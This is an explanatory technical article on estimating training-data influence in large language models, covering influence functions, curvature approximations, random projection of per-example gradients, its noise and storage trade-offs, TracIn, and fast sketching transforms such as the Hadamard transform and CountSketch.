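# Random projection of per-example gradients for influence estimates in large language models

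## Per-example gradients, influence scores and the storage problem

Training data attribution traces a machine-learning model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from. For a large language model, those examples are stretches of text, often many millions of them, and the behaviour may be a factual answer, a translation or an unwanted reply. Influence functions, which came into machine learning from robust statistics, score each training example by its contribution to the behaviour. The scores depend on a gradient for every training example, and each gradient of a large language model has billions of entries. To make the gradients manageable, random projection multiplies each one by a random matrix with few rows and keeps only the few thousand numbers that result.

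A model has $p$ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and learns from $n$ training examples. Its loss on an example measures how badly it predicts that example; for a language model, this is the negative log-probability of the text. The per-example gradient $g_{\text{train}}$ lists how fast the loss on one example changes as each parameter increases. Ordinary training sums the gradients over a batch without keeping the individual ones, so attribution requires computing them separately. The query is the output or behaviour whose sources someone wants to find, and $g_{\text{query}}$ is the gradient of its loss at the same parameter values.

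### From leaving an example out to a formula

An influence score estimates how the model's loss on a query would change if one training example had been missing. This change can be measured directly by deleting the example, retraining and comparing the losses, but that requires one training run per example. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied an older shortcut from statistics to neural networks. The method changes the example's weight by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ instead of deleting it, and calculates how the trained parameters would move.

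At the end of ideal training the average loss sits at its minimum, so its gradient is zero. Give one example an extra weight $\varepsilon$ and the minimum moves by some small vector $\Delta$. At the new minimum two pulls must cancel. The average loss, now slightly off its old minimum, has gradient $F\Delta$, where $F$ is the matrix of its second derivatives (the Hessian), and the reweighted example adds $\varepsilon g_{\text{train}}$. Hence $\Delta \approx -\varepsilon F^{-1} g_{\text{train}}$. Each example starts with weight $1/n$, so removing it means $\varepsilon = -1/n$ and a move of $\tfrac{1}{n}F^{-1}g_{\text{train}}$. The query's loss then changes by the inner product of that move with $g_{\text{query}}$. The factor $1/n$ is the same for every example and drops out of any ranking. With one safeguard, a small positive constant $\lambda$ on the diagonal of $F$, this gives the influence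 score:

$$\text{influence} = g_{\text{query}}^{\top}\,(F + \lambda I)^{-1}\,g_{\text{train}}$$

A positive score means that removing the example would raise the query's loss, so the example helped. The sign convention differs between papers. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that Koh and Liang originally reported the effect of adding weight to an example, which flips the sign.

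The shortcut works well on small models. Koh and Liang trained a classifier with 7,840 parameters on images of handwritten digits, then removed training images one at a time and retrained it each time. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones. For a small convolutional network that had not finished converging, the correlation between predicted and actual changes over the 100 most influential images was still 0.86.

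Large networks violate the assumptions of the derivation. Developers rarely train them all the way to a minimum, and the loss surface is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the usual fixes shift the score away from the leave-one-out effect. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) accept that shift and interpret the score as a more local quantity, how the parameters would respond to the example if a penalty kept them close to their trained values. They test their approximations against that response. An influence score for a language model is therefore already an approximation before anyone compresses a gradient.

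### Curvature, damping and whitening

The curvature matrix $F$ measures how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters change. Koh and Liang describe its inverse as measuring the "resistance" of the other training examples. If a step in some direction would sharply increase the loss on the other examples, one example can move the parameters only slightly in that direction. It can move them much further where the loss is nearly flat. Multiplying the gradient by $F^{-1}$ therefore divides each component by the curvature in its direction.

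For example, suppose a model has two parameters, with curvature 99 along the first and 1 along the second, $\lambda$ is 1, and the query's gradient is (10, 1). The influence score then divides the product of the query's and training example's gradient components by 100 for the first parameter and by 2 for the second.

| Training example | Gradient | Inner-product score | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|
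| A | (10, 0) | 100 | 1 |
| B | (5, 4) | 54 | 2.5 |
| C | (0, 10) | 10 | 5 |

The inner-product score omits $F$ and is simply $g_{\text{query}}^{\top} g_{\text{train}}$. It ranks A first, whereas the influence score ranks C first, because A's gradient aligns with the query's in a direction where the other data tightly constrain the model. In *GRASS*, Hu, Melkonian and colleagues (2025) describe the inner product as a widely used approximation of influence that takes little compute. Sindlinger and colleagues test a version called GradSim, which scales every gradient to unit length.

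Dropping $F$ can give misleading influence scores even for a very simple model. Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and picked a 7 as the test image. Many of the harmful training images were 7s, but without $F$ every 7 looked helpful and every 1 looked harmful.

The second derivatives of a network's loss can be negative, so researchers usually replace them with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters and never has negative curvature. For the usual language-model loss, this matrix equals the Fisher matrix, an average of outer products of gradients computed with target words drawn from the model's own predictions. Some of its eigenvalues, the curvatures along its principal directions, can still be zero. Adding the damping constant $\lambda$ to each eigenvalue makes the matrix invertible.

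The size of $\lambda$ also determines how much directions with small eigenvalues contribute to the score. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, rewrite the score by assuming that gradients have a typical size of about $\sqrt{\mu}$ along a direction with eigenvalue $\mu$. When gradient components are measured relative to that size, the direction has weight $\mu/(\mu+\lambda)$ in the score. The weight falls gradually as $\mu$ decreases, from 0.99 when $\mu$ is a hundred times $\lambda$ to about 0.01 when $\mu$ is a hundredth of it. Without damping, every direction would have weight 1.

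Whitening multiplies each gradient by $(F+\lambda I)^{-1/2}$, which splits the inverse evenly between the two gradients and makes the influence score an ordinary inner product of the whitened vectors. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) treats this inner product as the quantity a compression method should preserve. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the standard theorem on random projection, helps control how much projection changes inner products, but Hu and colleagues caution that it does not fully justify the score when one also projects the curvature and then inverts it.

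The full $F$ of a large model has $p^2$ entries, which is too many to store. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats the layers as independent and approximates each layer's curvature from two small matrices, one summarising the layer's inputs and the other the loss gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, these matrices have 34 million entries between them, compared with about 280 trillion in the exact block of $F$. EK-FAC keeps the principal directions that K-FAC finds and re-estimates the curvature along each from the mean square of the gradients. Grosse and colleagues used it to compute influence scores for models of up to 52 billion parameters.

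### The storage arithmetic

For a model with 8 billion parameters, each per-example gradient has 8 billion entries and takes 16 GB to store in half precision, at two bytes per entry. Storing the gradients for a million examples, a small fraction of a pretraining corpus, would take 16 petabytes.

Random projection replaces each gradient $g$ with $Pg$, where $P$ is a random $k \times p$ matrix. With $k = 8{,}192$, each projected gradient takes 16 KB, and the million together take about 16 GB, as much as a single full gradient. This cuts storage by a factor of $p/k$, here nearly a million. The curvature matrix also shrinks from $p \times p$ to $k \times k$, which is 67 million entries, and a single GPU can invert it.

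In practice, stores can be much larger than this, because some methods project each layer separately and keep thousands of numbers per layer. Choe and colleagues built a 3.5 TB store for Meta's Llama3-8B-Instruct from a billion tokens of web text. Their timing figures imply about 1.9 million training sequences, or roughly 1.8 MB per sequence. That is about a hundred times the 16 KB in the example above, but still almost 9,000 times smaller than a full gradient.

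### Keeping the gradients or computing them again

With a gradient store, the work has two stages, which Hu and colleagues call cache and attribute. The cache stage runs once. It computes the gradient of each training example, compresses it, and adds it to a running estimate of the curvature, then multiplies the compressed gradients by the inverse curvature and saves them. The attribute stage runs for each query. It computes one new gradient, compresses it in the same way, and takes $n$ short inner products with the saved gradients. Database engineers have already worked at length on finding the largest of many inner products.

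The alternative is to recompute the training gradients for each batch of queries instead of storing them. One multiplies the query gradients by the inverse curvature, then goes through the training data, computing each example's gradient, taking its inner products with the results and discarding it. Grosse and colleagues used this method. Storing full gradients would not have helped them, since loading one from disk is slower than recomputing it. Their bottleneck was memory for the query gradients, so they approximated each layer's query gradient with a rank-32 matrix. This let hundreds of queries fit in memory and share one pass over the training data, with negligible error in the scores.

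Either way, the expensive step is computing a gradient for every training example. According to *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024), building a store is equivalent to about one epoch of training. Choe and colleagues note that one such pass at pretraining scale often costs more than a million dollars. Storing the gradients requires only one pass, while recomputing them requires a new pass for every batch of queries.

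Choe and colleagues measured the difference in speed on an A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. Recomputation with EK-FAC processed 12.2 pairs of training example and query per second, while their method, reading from the store, processed about 79,000. They estimate that recomputation would take 11,300 GPU hours for 256 queries against the billion tokens. At their measured speeds, building the store takes about 59 hours and answering the 256 queries takes less than two. They assume prices of roughly $4 an hour for a GPU and 3 cents an hour for a terabyte of disk, so the recomputation would cost about $45,000, while storing 3.5 TB costs about 10 cents an hour.

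That comparison probably overstates the store's advantage. The recomputation run held only four queries at a time, so it needed 64 passes over the data at about 177 hours each. If it had batched all 256 queries using Grosse and colleagues' method, one pass might have been enough, and by a rough estimate recomputation would have taken three times as many hours as the store rather than 185 times.

Recomputation is therefore a reasonable choice when all the queries are ready and fit into one batch, particularly as it leaves the training gradients uncompressed. It also takes little compute when a filter has already reduced the number of candidates. Grosse and colleagues sometimes kept only the 10,000 sequences with the most word overlap with the query, but this filter misses sequences related to the query in meaning but not in wording. Storing the gradients takes less compute when queries keep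 arriving for the same model. However, stored gradients are specific to one set of parameters, so further training makes them out of date. Whoever builds the store must also decide what to keep before knowing what the later queries will be, which Heo and colleagues treat as the central difficulty of compression.

### Fidelity and the linear datamodeling score

Researchers judge compressed scores in two ways. The first is fidelity, the agreement between scores from compressed gradients and scores from uncompressed ones, which can be measured without retraining. Heo and colleagues measure it by rank correlation over all the training examples and by NDCG@20, a measure from search-engine research of agreement near the top of the list. Fidelity is always relative to a particular uncompressed score, in their case EK-FAC influence, so compressed scores that match it closely also share its errors.

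The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests attribution scores against retrained models. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *TRAK*, along with the projection-based attribution method of the same name. They draw random, equal-sized subsets of the training data, train a model on each, and record each model's output on the query, such as the log-probability of a given answer. The predicted output for each subset is the sum of its examples' attribution scores. LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, averaged over queries. In practice, a stable estimate takes 100 to 500 retrained models, which is feasible for small models but not for large ones.

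A method can have high fidelity to the inner-product score and a low LDS, or the reverse. Suppose retraining confirms the influence scores of 1, 2.5 and 5 for examples A, B and C in the table. Keeping only the first entry of each gradient gives compressed inner-product scores of 100, 50 and 0. These rank the examples exactly as the full inner products do, so fidelity to the inner-product score is perfect. But among models retrained on each pair of examples, the one trained on B and C does best on the query, followed by A and C, then A and B. The compressed scores predict the opposite order, so the LDS is −1. Keeping only the second entry gives 0, 4 and 10. These scores reverse the full inner-product ranking but predict the order of the retrained models correctly, so the LDS is +1.

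*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyzes the errors from linearization and projection separately, in theory, for models with fewer parameters than training examples. Treating the network as linear in its parameters introduces a substantial error even before projection, but highly influential examples can still be distinguished from uninfluential ones. Projection can then add another significant error. Fidelity reflects only the projection error, while LDS reflects both.

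In practice, LDS and fidelity to EK-FAC tend to rise together. Heo and colleagues compared them across many compression settings on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and found a rank correlation of 0.95 when they measured fidelity by NDCG@20 and 0.84 when they measured it over the whole ranking. Although this result comes from one small model and one dataset, they rely on it when they use fidelity alone for models of up to 32 billion parameters, which are too large to retrain hundreds of times.

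## How random projection preserves gradient inner products

The inner-product score $g_{\text{query}}^{\top} g_{\text{train}}$ is the easiest to compress because it involves no curvature matrix. Random projection replaces it with $(Pg_{\text{query}})^{\top}(Pg_{\text{train}})$, the inner product of two vectors of much lower dimension $k$. On average over random choices of $P$, this equals the original. The typical error depends on $k$ and the lengths of the two gradients, and hardly at all on the number of parameters. It is small compared with the product of those lengths but can easily exceed the inner product itself, so the choice of $k$ matters.

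### Right on average, with a known variance

Each entry of the $k \times p$ matrix $P$ is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1, divided by $\sqrt{k}$. The random numbers are usually Gaussian or random signs (+1 or −1 with equal probability). Multiplying a gradient by one row of $P$ gives a randomly weighted sum of the gradient's entries.

Take one row before the division by $\sqrt{k}$ and call its entries $r_1, \dots, r_p$. It produces one number from each gradient, and the product of the two numbers is

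$$\sum_a \sum_b r_a r_b \, g_{\text{query},a} \, g_{\text{train},b}.$$

When $a$ and $b$ differ, $r_a$ and $r_b$ are independent with mean zero, so $r_a r_b$ averages to zero. When $a = b$, the factor is $r_a^2$, which averages to 1. On average only the matching terms survive, and their sum is the inner product. With the division by $\sqrt{k}$ restored, each row contributes $1/k$ of the inner product on average, and the $k$ rows add up to all of it:

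$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Pg_{\text{query}})^{\top}(Pg_{\text{train}})\right] = g_{\text{query}}^{\top} g_{\text{train}}.$$

Suppose a model has two parameters and the projection is a single row of random signs. Let the gradients be (3, 1) and (2, −1), whose inner product is 5. If the two signs agree, the projected values are 4 and 1, or −4 and −1, and their product is 4. If the signs differ, the values are 2 and 3, or −2 and −3, and their product is 6. The two cases are equally likely, so the average product is 5, which equals the original inner product.

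The cross terms cancel only on average. In any single draw of $P$ they are still there, and they are the noise. For Gaussian entries the variance is

$$\frac{|g_{\text{query}}|^2\,|g_{\text{train}}|^2 + (g_{\text{query}}^{\top} g_{\text{train}})^2}{k}.$$

This follows from a standard fact about Gaussian variables. The values $x$ and $y$ from one row (again before the division) are jointly Gaussian, with variances $|g_{\text{query}}|^2$ and $|g_{\text{train}}|^2$ and covariance $g_{\text{query}}^{\top} g_{\text{train}}$. For such a pair, the mean of $x^2y^2$ is the product of the variances plus twice the squared covariance. Subtracting the squared mean of $xy$, which equals the squared covariance, gives the variance of $xy$. Averaging over $k$ independent rows divides that variance by $k$.

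Random signs give slightly lower variance. *OPORP* (Li and Li, 2023) gives a general variance formula in which using signs subtracts $2\sum_a g_{\text{query},a}^2\, g_{\text{train},a}^2$ from the numerator. In the two-parameter example, this cuts the variance from 75 to 1. When a gradient's length is spread over millions of entries, the subtracted sum is negligible and the two choices are about equally noisy.

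For gradients of unit length, the inner product is the cosine $\rho$, and the variance simplifies to $(1+\rho^2)/k$, the form that Li (2019) uses in *Sign-Full Random Projections*. When the cosine is near zero, the standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt{k}$.

The derivation works only if the same $P$ projects the training gradients and the query gradient. If the two projections used independent matrices, the matching terms would contain products of two unrelated random numbers instead of squares. These terms would average to zero like all the rest, and every score would be pure noise. $P$ must therefore be exactly reproducible for as long as the gradient store is in use. For a model with 8 billion parameters and $k = 4{,}096$, a dense $P$ has 33 trillion entries, so in practice whoever builds the store saves the random seed and regenerates the matrix.

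The stored gradients also all use a single draw of $P$, whereas the derivation averages over many draws. Repeating a query therefore gives the same error each time. Two nearly identical training examples also get nearly identical errors, so agreement between their scores does not show that the scores are accurate. To see the noise, one has to project the gradients again with a new draw of $P$.

### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

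The variance describes one pair of gradients, but a store must preserve a query's inner products with all $n$ training examples at once. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) applies to whole sets of vectors. For any $n$ points, a random projection with $k$ of order $\log(n)/\varepsilon^2$ will, with high probability, keep every pairwise distance within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$.

The required $k$ grows only logarithmically with $n$ because the number of pairs grows as $n^2$, while the chance that the projection distorts a particular pair by more than $\varepsilon$ shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows. Going from a million examples to a billion therefore raises the required $k$ by only half. Greater precision requires a much larger increase, since halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples $k$. The required $k$ does not depend on the number of parameters, which is why the method suits very large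 models.

A guarantee about distances gives one about inner products through the identity

$$4\,g_{\text{query}}^{\top} g_{\text{train}} = |g_{\text{query}} + g_{\text{train}}|^2 - |g_{\text{query}} - g_{\text{train}}|^2.$$

The lemma, in its common form for squared distances, applies to the gradients and their negatives, so each squared length on the right is off by at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of itself. If both gradients have unit length, the two squared lengths sum to 4. The right-hand side is then off by at most $4\varepsilon$, and the inner product by at most $\varepsilon$. For gradients of other lengths, the bound is $\varepsilon\,|g_{\text{query}}|\,|g_{\text{train}}|$.

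So the error bound scales with the lengths of the gradients and does not shrink when their inner product is small. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the estimate of a cosine of 0.8 falls between 0.7 and 0.9, which is accurate enough for most purposes. The estimate of a cosine of 0.03 falls between −0.07 and 0.13, so even its sign is uncertain. Estimating it to within 10% of its own value would take $\varepsilon = 0.003$ and a $k$ about 1,100 times as large. The lemma also does not guarantee that rankings are preserved, because two training examples whose cosines differ by less than $2\varepsilon$ can swap places. It does not cover scores that use inverted curvature either, because, as *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) explains, projection also changes the matrix being inverted.

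### Noise in a ranking of a million examples

Small errors matter most when searching for the few highest scores in a very large set, which is what attribution usually involves. Suppose a million training examples have gradients exactly perpendicular to the query's gradient, and one more has a gradient whose true cosine with the query's is 0.03. At $k = 4{,}096$, the noise in each estimated cosine has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. The related example then scores higher than any given unrelated one about nine times out of ten, so on average tens of thousands of the unrelated examples score above it.

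But the related example is ranked against a million unrelated ones. The largest of a million independent Gaussian draws is typically about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, which here is a cosine of about 0.08. Around 27,000 of the unrelated examples will score above 0.03, so the related example typically ranks somewhere near 27,000th, too low for anyone reading the top of the list to see it.

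The same calculation for a smaller and a larger projection gives very different results. The last column assumes two bytes per number.

| $k$ | Noise on a cosine near zero | Largest spurious cosine among a million | Unrelated examples scoring above 0.03 | Storage for a million gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.088 | 0.43 | 367,000 | 0.26 GB |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.08 | 27,000 | 8.2 GB |
| 65,536 | 0.004 | 0.02 | none | 131 GB |

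The largest spurious cosine falls to 0.03 at a $k$ of about 26,000. The related example's estimated cosine is also noisy, so it takes a $k$ of about 52,000 for that example to rank first almost every time. If its true cosine were 0.3 instead, 4,096 dimensions would be ample, but 128 would still leave it ranked below unrelated examples. A sensible $k$ therefore depends on how large the cosines of related examples are, which one can measure by computing uncompressed gradients for a small sample before building the store.

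In real gradients, unrelated examples also have small non-zero cosines with the query, which make relevant examples harder to pick out in the ranking even without compression. But relevant examples usually occur in groups, and projection gives a much smaller relative error for a group's total score than for an individual score. Because projection is linear, the sum of the projected gradients equals the projection of their sum. If 1,000 examples each have a cosine of 0.03 with the query and are otherwise unrelated to one another, their scores add up to 30, and at $k = 4{,}096$ the noise on that total is only about 0.8. A projection too coarse to find any one of these examples can still show clearly that the group matters, provided that someone already knows which examples belong to it.

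*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer a made-up trigger word with a made-up reply, then tries to trace the behaviour back to the training responses that produced it. Its software, BehaviorTrace, compresses each gradient to $k = 65{,}536$ numbers with a count-sketch, which gives each entry a random sign and adds it to one of $k$ buckets. By Li and Li's formulas, a count-sketch has the same variance as a dense matrix of random signs with the same $k$.

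Nautiyal computed scores directly from these sketches and did not project them further to 128 dimensions, because the extra noise on a cosine, about 0.09, would have been "comparable to the signal". Across three training runs, the gradient on the made-up reply had cosines of 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295 with a target gradient built from places where the reply occurred in the model's own responses. The smallest of these is 1.3 standard deviations of the projection noise from zero at $k = 128$, and 29 at $k = 65{,}536$. Attribution scores for entire responses were still unstable from run to run despite the low projection noise.

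An earlier version of the software also kept 65,536 numbers per gradient, but mistakenly took the first 65,536 entries. These covered about 43 rows of the model's token embedding table, and none of those rows belonged to the trigger tokens, so the scores could not have detected the behaviour however strong it was. A random projection with the same $k$ draws on every entry, so it captures a signal confined to a few parameters, though with added noise.

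### What normalising the gradients changes

Some training examples have much longer gradients than others, usually because the model predicts them badly, and long gradients produce large inner products with almost any query. Projection makes this worse because it adds noise proportional to gradient length. If an example unrelated to the query has a gradient ten times as long as those of other examples, its noise is also ten times as large, and such examples can by chance fill the top of a ranking computed from projected gradients.

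Scaling every gradient to unit length gives all unrelated examples the same amount of projection noise. Choenni, Shutova and Garrette (2023) do this in *Examining Modularity in Multilingual LMs via Language-Specialized Subnetworks*. They fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual language model, on 10,000 examples in five languages for each of three tasks, and ranked the training examples by cosine similarity because dominating gradients are a known problem in multilingual training. Their projection dimension was only 256, which for a plain random projection means noise of about 0.06 on a cosine near zero. That much noise would make it hard to pick out single examples, but they relied on totals, counting which languages the top 100 training examples came from for each of 500 test sentences per language.

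Normalising discards the length of a gradient, which matters because an example with a long gradient moves the parameters further during training. The cosine measures only whether two examples move the parameters in the same direction.

Gradients can be scaled to unit length before projection or after it. Both approaches approximate the same cosine $\rho$, but scaling afterwards gives a less noisy estimate. For large $k$, Li gives its variance as $(1-\rho^2)^2/k$, compared with $(1+\rho^2)/k$ for scaling first, with a small bias of order $1/k$. When a draw of $P$ stretches two similar gradients, it inflates both their inner product and their lengths. Dividing by the projected lengths removes the shared error, so two identical gradients always have an estimated cosine of exactly 1.

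Normalising after projection reduces the variance by a factor of 50 at a cosine of 0.9, but by less than half a percent at 0.03. It therefore makes the scores of near-copies of the query more precise but does almost nothing for the weak similarities that get lost in a ranking. To recover inner products, Li and Li multiply the estimated cosine by the lengths of the original vectors, which requires storing one extra number per gradient.

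### From regression diagnostics to TracIn

Researchers used random projection to estimate influence in regression before anyone applied it to the gradients of neural networks. In *Influence Sketching* (2016), Wojnowicz, Cruz and colleagues at the security company Cylance wanted to find which of 2.3 million program files most affected a malware classifier, so that human analysts could check those files first. They started from Cook's distance, a 1977 statistic that measures how far a regression's coefficients move when one sample is left out. It multiplies the squared prediction error by a term that grows with the sample's leverage, a measure of how unusual its features are.

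Computing leverage requires inverting a matrix with one row and column per feature. With 98,450 features, that matrix has almost 10 billion entries. Wojnowicz and colleagues used a sparse random matrix to project the feature vectors to $k = 5{,}000$ dimensions, which left a much smaller matrix to invert. Scoring all the files took about an hour and a half on one cloud machine. They projected features rather than gradients, but the difference is slight in logistic regression because the per-example gradient is the feature vector times the prediction error.

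A deletion test supported the scores. Retraining without the 230,000 highest-scoring files, about 10% of the training set, cut accuracy on new files from 99.47% to 90.24%, while removing the same number of files at random left it at 99.45%. The analysts also examined the ten most influential files that were labeled "clean" but that the model classified as malicious. Eight turned out to be malicious or at least suspect.

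Wojnowicz and colleagues computed the scores again with an independent random matrix, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.9995. This looks far better than the noise calculations above would suggest, but the task was easier. Leverage compares a file's features with themselves, and the relative noise in the inner product of a vector with itself is $\sqrt{2/k}$, or 2% at $k = 5{,}000$. Also, 0.1% of the files accounted for 6.3% of the total influence, and a few large values can raise a correlation. This correlation is therefore not evidence that a projection of this size preserves small inner products between different examples.

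Neural networks were left as future work. Four years later, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, a score made entirely of gradient inner products. It follows from a single training step. When gradient descent uses a training example with step size $\eta$, the parameters move by $-\eta\, g_{\text{train}}$, and to first order the query's loss falls by $\eta\, g_{\text{query}}^{\top} g_{\text{train}}$. Adding up these reductions over every step that used the example gives its total contribution. Replaying every step is impractical, so the working version uses checkpoints, copies of the parameters saved during training:

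$$\text{TracIn} = \sum_{c} \eta_c \; \big(g_{\text{query}}^{(c)}\big)^{\top} g_{\text{train}}^{(c)},$$

where $c$ runs over the checkpoints and both gradients use the parameters saved at $c$.

TracIn and leave-one-out influence measure different things. If the training data contain two copies of an example, deleting one may change nothing, so its leave-one-out influence is close to zero, while TracIn assigns influence to both. TracIn also does not assume that training has reached a minimum. On a small digit classifier, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the first-order estimate and the actual change in loss at each step. Using checkpoints is a cruder approximation, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, names reliance on a few selected checkpoints as a possible source of error.

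TracIn found bad labels even though it leaves out curvature. Garima and colleagues corrupted 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and ranked the training images by each image's influence on its own loss, using only the last layer of the network. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabeled images. With influence functions, also restricted to the last layer, the first 20% contained fewer than half. This test again measures each example's influence on itself, so it is weak evidence about ranking training data for a separate query.

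An appendix to Garima and colleagues' paper describes a gradient store like those now in use, built with a Gaussian projection matrix. It joins the projected gradients from all the checkpoints into one long vector, so that the sum over checkpoints becomes a single inner product and standard nearest-neighbour software can search the store quickly. The store grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints, and projecting each gradient takes $k$ multiplications per parameter. For fully connected layers, Garima and colleagues therefore also proposed a projection that needs less computation, which applies a small random matrix to each side of the layer's gradient.

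## Fast and sparse projection matrices

For a large language model, projecting a gradient with a dense random matrix takes more computation than producing the gradient. With 8 billion parameters and $k = 8{,}192$, the matrix $P$ has $6.6 \times 10^{13}$ entries, or 131 TB in half precision. Applying it takes a multiplication and an addition per entry, about $1.3 \times 10^{14}$ operations per example. The forward and backward passes on a 512-token text take about $2.5 \times 10^{13}$ operations, a fifth as many, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

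Regenerating $P$ from a random seed solves only the memory problem. The program draws a chunk of $P$, multiplies the gradient by it, discards the chunk, and draws the same numbers again for the next batch. It still does every multiplication, and it must also generate the random numbers. In *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape*, Schioppa (2024) timed the code that Park and colleagues released for TRAK, which works this way. On a V100, an older Nvidia GPU, projecting one GPT-2 gradient took 0.36 seconds at $k = 4{,}096$ and 15.5 seconds at $k = 262{,}144$. Keeping the matrix in memory was no faster, because the V100 could hold only 32 rows at a time for the token embeddings. Projecting that one layer's gradient to 4,096 numbers took about 4 seconds.

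A random projection $P$ preserves inner products on average whenever the mean of $P^{\top}P$ over random draws is the identity matrix. Matrices with fewer than $kp$ independent random numbers can meet this condition with much less computation. They differ in how far the inner products from a single draw can deviate from their average, and for which gradients.

### The randomised Hadamard transform

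The simplest cheap projection picks $k$ entries of the gradient at random. It fails when a few entries hold most of the gradient's length, because the sample usually misses them. Ailon and Chazelle's fast Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform first spreads the gradient over all the coordinates, so that almost any sample is representative. It does this with a Hadamard matrix, which *Lectures on Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2017) defines recursively:

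$$H_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad H_{2m} = \begin{bmatrix} H_m & H_m \\ H_m & -H_m \end{bmatrix}.$$

Every entry of a $p \times p$ Hadamard matrix is +1 or −1, so each output is a signed sum of all the inputs. Dividing the matrix by $\sqrt{p}$ makes the transform a rotation (possibly with a reflection), so it preserves lengths and inner products.

The common version today is the subsampled randomised Hadamard transform, which Woodruff's survey *Sketching as a Tool for Numerical Linear Algebra* (2014) presents as a slight variant of Ailon and Chazelle's original. It pads the gradient with zeros until its length is a power of two, flips the sign of each entry at random and applies the Hadamard matrix. It then keeps $k$ randomly chosen outputs and multiplies them by $\sqrt{p/k}$, where $p$ is now the padded length. *The Fast Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform is Even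 Faster* (2022) describes the original as using a sparse random matrix instead of the random choice of outputs.

The gradient (4, 0, 0, 0) has squared length 16. If we sample two of its four coordinates and rescale without first applying the Hadamard transform, the result has squared length 32 when the sample includes the first coordinate and 0 when it does not. The transform turns the gradient into (2, 2, 2, 2), up to a common sign, so any two entries give a squared length of exactly 16 after rescaling.

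Without the random signs, the transform could concentrate a gradient that was already spread out, for example by turning (2, 2, 2, 2) into (4, 0, 0, 0). Flipping signs at random first makes this very unlikely for a gradient with many entries. Freksen explains in *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms* (2021) that a very sparse matrix suffices when a vector's largest entry is small relative to its norm, and that the randomised Hadamard step ensures this with high probability.

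The recursion also makes the transform fast. Each level transforms the two halves of the vector separately, then adds and subtracts the results. This takes $p$ additions or subtractions per level, and there are $\log_2 p$ levels. A gradient of 8 billion entries is padded to $2^{33}$, so the transform takes about $2.8 \times 10^{11}$ operations, about 460 times fewer than the dense matrix. Computing only the $k$ outputs that the sample keeps reduces the number of levels from 33 to about 13.

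In a variant of their compression method, Heo and colleagues apply a Hadamard transform to the 262,144 coordinates that an earlier step retains for each layer. The transform replaces the learned dense matrix of their main version, which takes about 1 GB per layer at 2,048 outputs.

The transform has to process every coordinate, even if most of the gradient is zero. *A Sparse Johnson–Lindenstrauss Transform* (Dasgupta, Kumar and Sarlós, 2010) gives this as its weakness for sparse inputs. The transform also mixes all the coordinates, so applying it to a whole model's gradient requires assembling that gradient first. Padding can nearly double the work when $p$ is just above a power of two.

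### Sparse transforms and CountSketch

In a sparse transform, each column of the projection matrix $P$ has only $s$ non-zero entries, so each coordinate of the gradient contributes to only $s$ of the $k$ outputs. CountSketch, which Nautiyal's BehaviorTrace uses, is the case $s = 1$, where a hash function determines each coordinate's output bucket and sign.

Here is a CountSketch of two gradients with six coordinates and three buckets.

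| Coordinate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Sign | + | − | − | + | + | − |
| $g_{\text{query}}$ | 3 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| $g_{\text{train}}$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 3 |

For the query, bucket 1 holds 1 − 4 = −3, bucket 2 holds 3 + 2 = 5, and bucket 3 holds 0. The training gradient is compressed in the same way to (−3, 2, −2). The inner product of the compressed vectors is 9 + 10 + 0 = 19, while the true value is 18. The error comes from coordinates that share a bucket. Coordinates 1 and 3 add 4, coordinates 4 and 6 subtract 3, and coordinates 2 and 5 happen to contribute nothing. With the opposite sign on coordinate 3, the estimate would have been 11.

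The projection takes one addition per non-zero entry of the gradient, whatever the value of $k$, though a larger $k$ requires more storage. For a full gradient of 8 billion entries, this is about 16,000 times less arithmetic than the dense matrix requires at $k = 8{,}192$, and a gradient with many zeros takes even less.

CountSketch has the same variance as a dense sign matrix but can distribute the error very differently. For example, if a gradient has only two non-zero entries, equal in size, and $k = 4{,}096$, the entries land in different buckets 4,095 times out of 4,096, and the sketch preserves the squared length exactly. Otherwise they collide, and the squared length either doubles or drops to zero. A dense sign matrix would nearly always be off by a percent or two. When a gradient's length is spread over many thousands of coordinates, the collisions average out and this difference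 disappears.

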